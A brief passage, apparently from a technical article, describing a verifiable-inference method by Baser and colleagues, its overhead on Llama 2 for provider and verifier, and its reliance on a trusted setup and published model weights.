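Baser and colleagues designed their own method so that the verifier wouldn't need a GPU. For Llama 2, the overhead is 0.97% of inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier. But the method assumes a trusted setup and a published model, so it doesn't suit a company that keeps its weights secret.
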